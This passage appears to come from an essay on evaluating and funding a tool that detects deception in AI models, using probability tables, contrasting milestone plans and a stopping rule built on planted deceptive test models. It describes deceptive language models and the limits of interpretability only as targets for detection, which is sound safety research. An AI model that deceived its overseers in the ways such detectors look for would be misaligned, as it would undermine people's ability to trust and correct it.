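The last number is low because a detector needs reliable examples of deception to learn from, and Baig and colleagues note that it is hard to establish what a model believes and intends. It is also hard to interpret a result when a detector finds no deception. Many tools analyze a simplified stand-in for the model, and Barez and colleagues warn that finding no deception mechanism in the stand-in does not mean the model has none. *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* argues that errors in the best tools rule out very confident conclusions, even if models can't deliberately disguise their thoughts.

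| Change to the plan | Works | Adopted | Answers the question | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| Perfect engineering | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Certain adoption | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| Better evidence about deception | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.08 |
| Much better evidence | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.16 |

Perfect engineering would add one percentage point. Raising the chance of an answer from 0.1 to 0.125 would add as much, and that chance has far more room to improve than the engineering does. The team could raise it by paying for models whose deception somebody can verify, or by comparing the detector with simpler methods before building the full platform.

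The three chances are not entirely separate. A more accurate detector would attract more users and give better answers, so work on accuracy can raise all three. Work on speed, a nicer interface or support for more models does much less to raise them all, and a platform team can easily spend its time on that instead.

It may also be that no amount of money can raise the last number much. In that case a funder should compare the whole project with other uses of the money. A 4 percent chance of catching dangerous deception could still be worth paying for, but that chance falls to 2 percent if the answer is only 50 percent likely to arrive in time to matter.

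### Two sets of milestones

The same imaginary team could write either of these two-year plans.

| Month | Milestones by output | Milestones by mission |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | The platform can read five open models | Another team has made 60 test models, 30 of them deceptive in ways it can verify, and kept secret which they are |
| 12 | 500 people have registered | With the detector, outside investigators catch at least six more of the 30 than with the best simpler method, and raise no more false alarms |
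| 18 | The platform supports 20 models and runs twice as fast | The advantage holds on a new family of models and on kinds of deception the builders never saw |
| 24 | The documentation is complete and 1,000 people have registered | A developer has changed a decision about a real model because of a warning that other evidence confirmed |

The team could reach every output milestone with a detector that works no better than reading the model's answers. It could also build excellent software and still miss the mission milestone at month 12, in which case the funder would find out with half the time left.

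The mission milestones also have flaws. Planted deception may be easier to detect than natural deception, and the team can't control whether a developer encounters a deceptive model in the second year. The month 24 milestone should therefore inform the decision about further funding, but missing it shouldn't by itself count as failure.

The funder should write the stopping condition before the work begins and have somebody outside the team apply it. If the detector shows no advantage at month 12, the team gets one more attempt within three months, with new investigators and better training, because people and agents sometimes ignore good evidence from an unfamiliar tool. If the second attempt also fails, the funder stops paying for the detector, however many people have registered. It keeps the 60 test models available and the answers secret for as long as the models resemble those people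 use, so the next team can find out much sooner whether its detector works.
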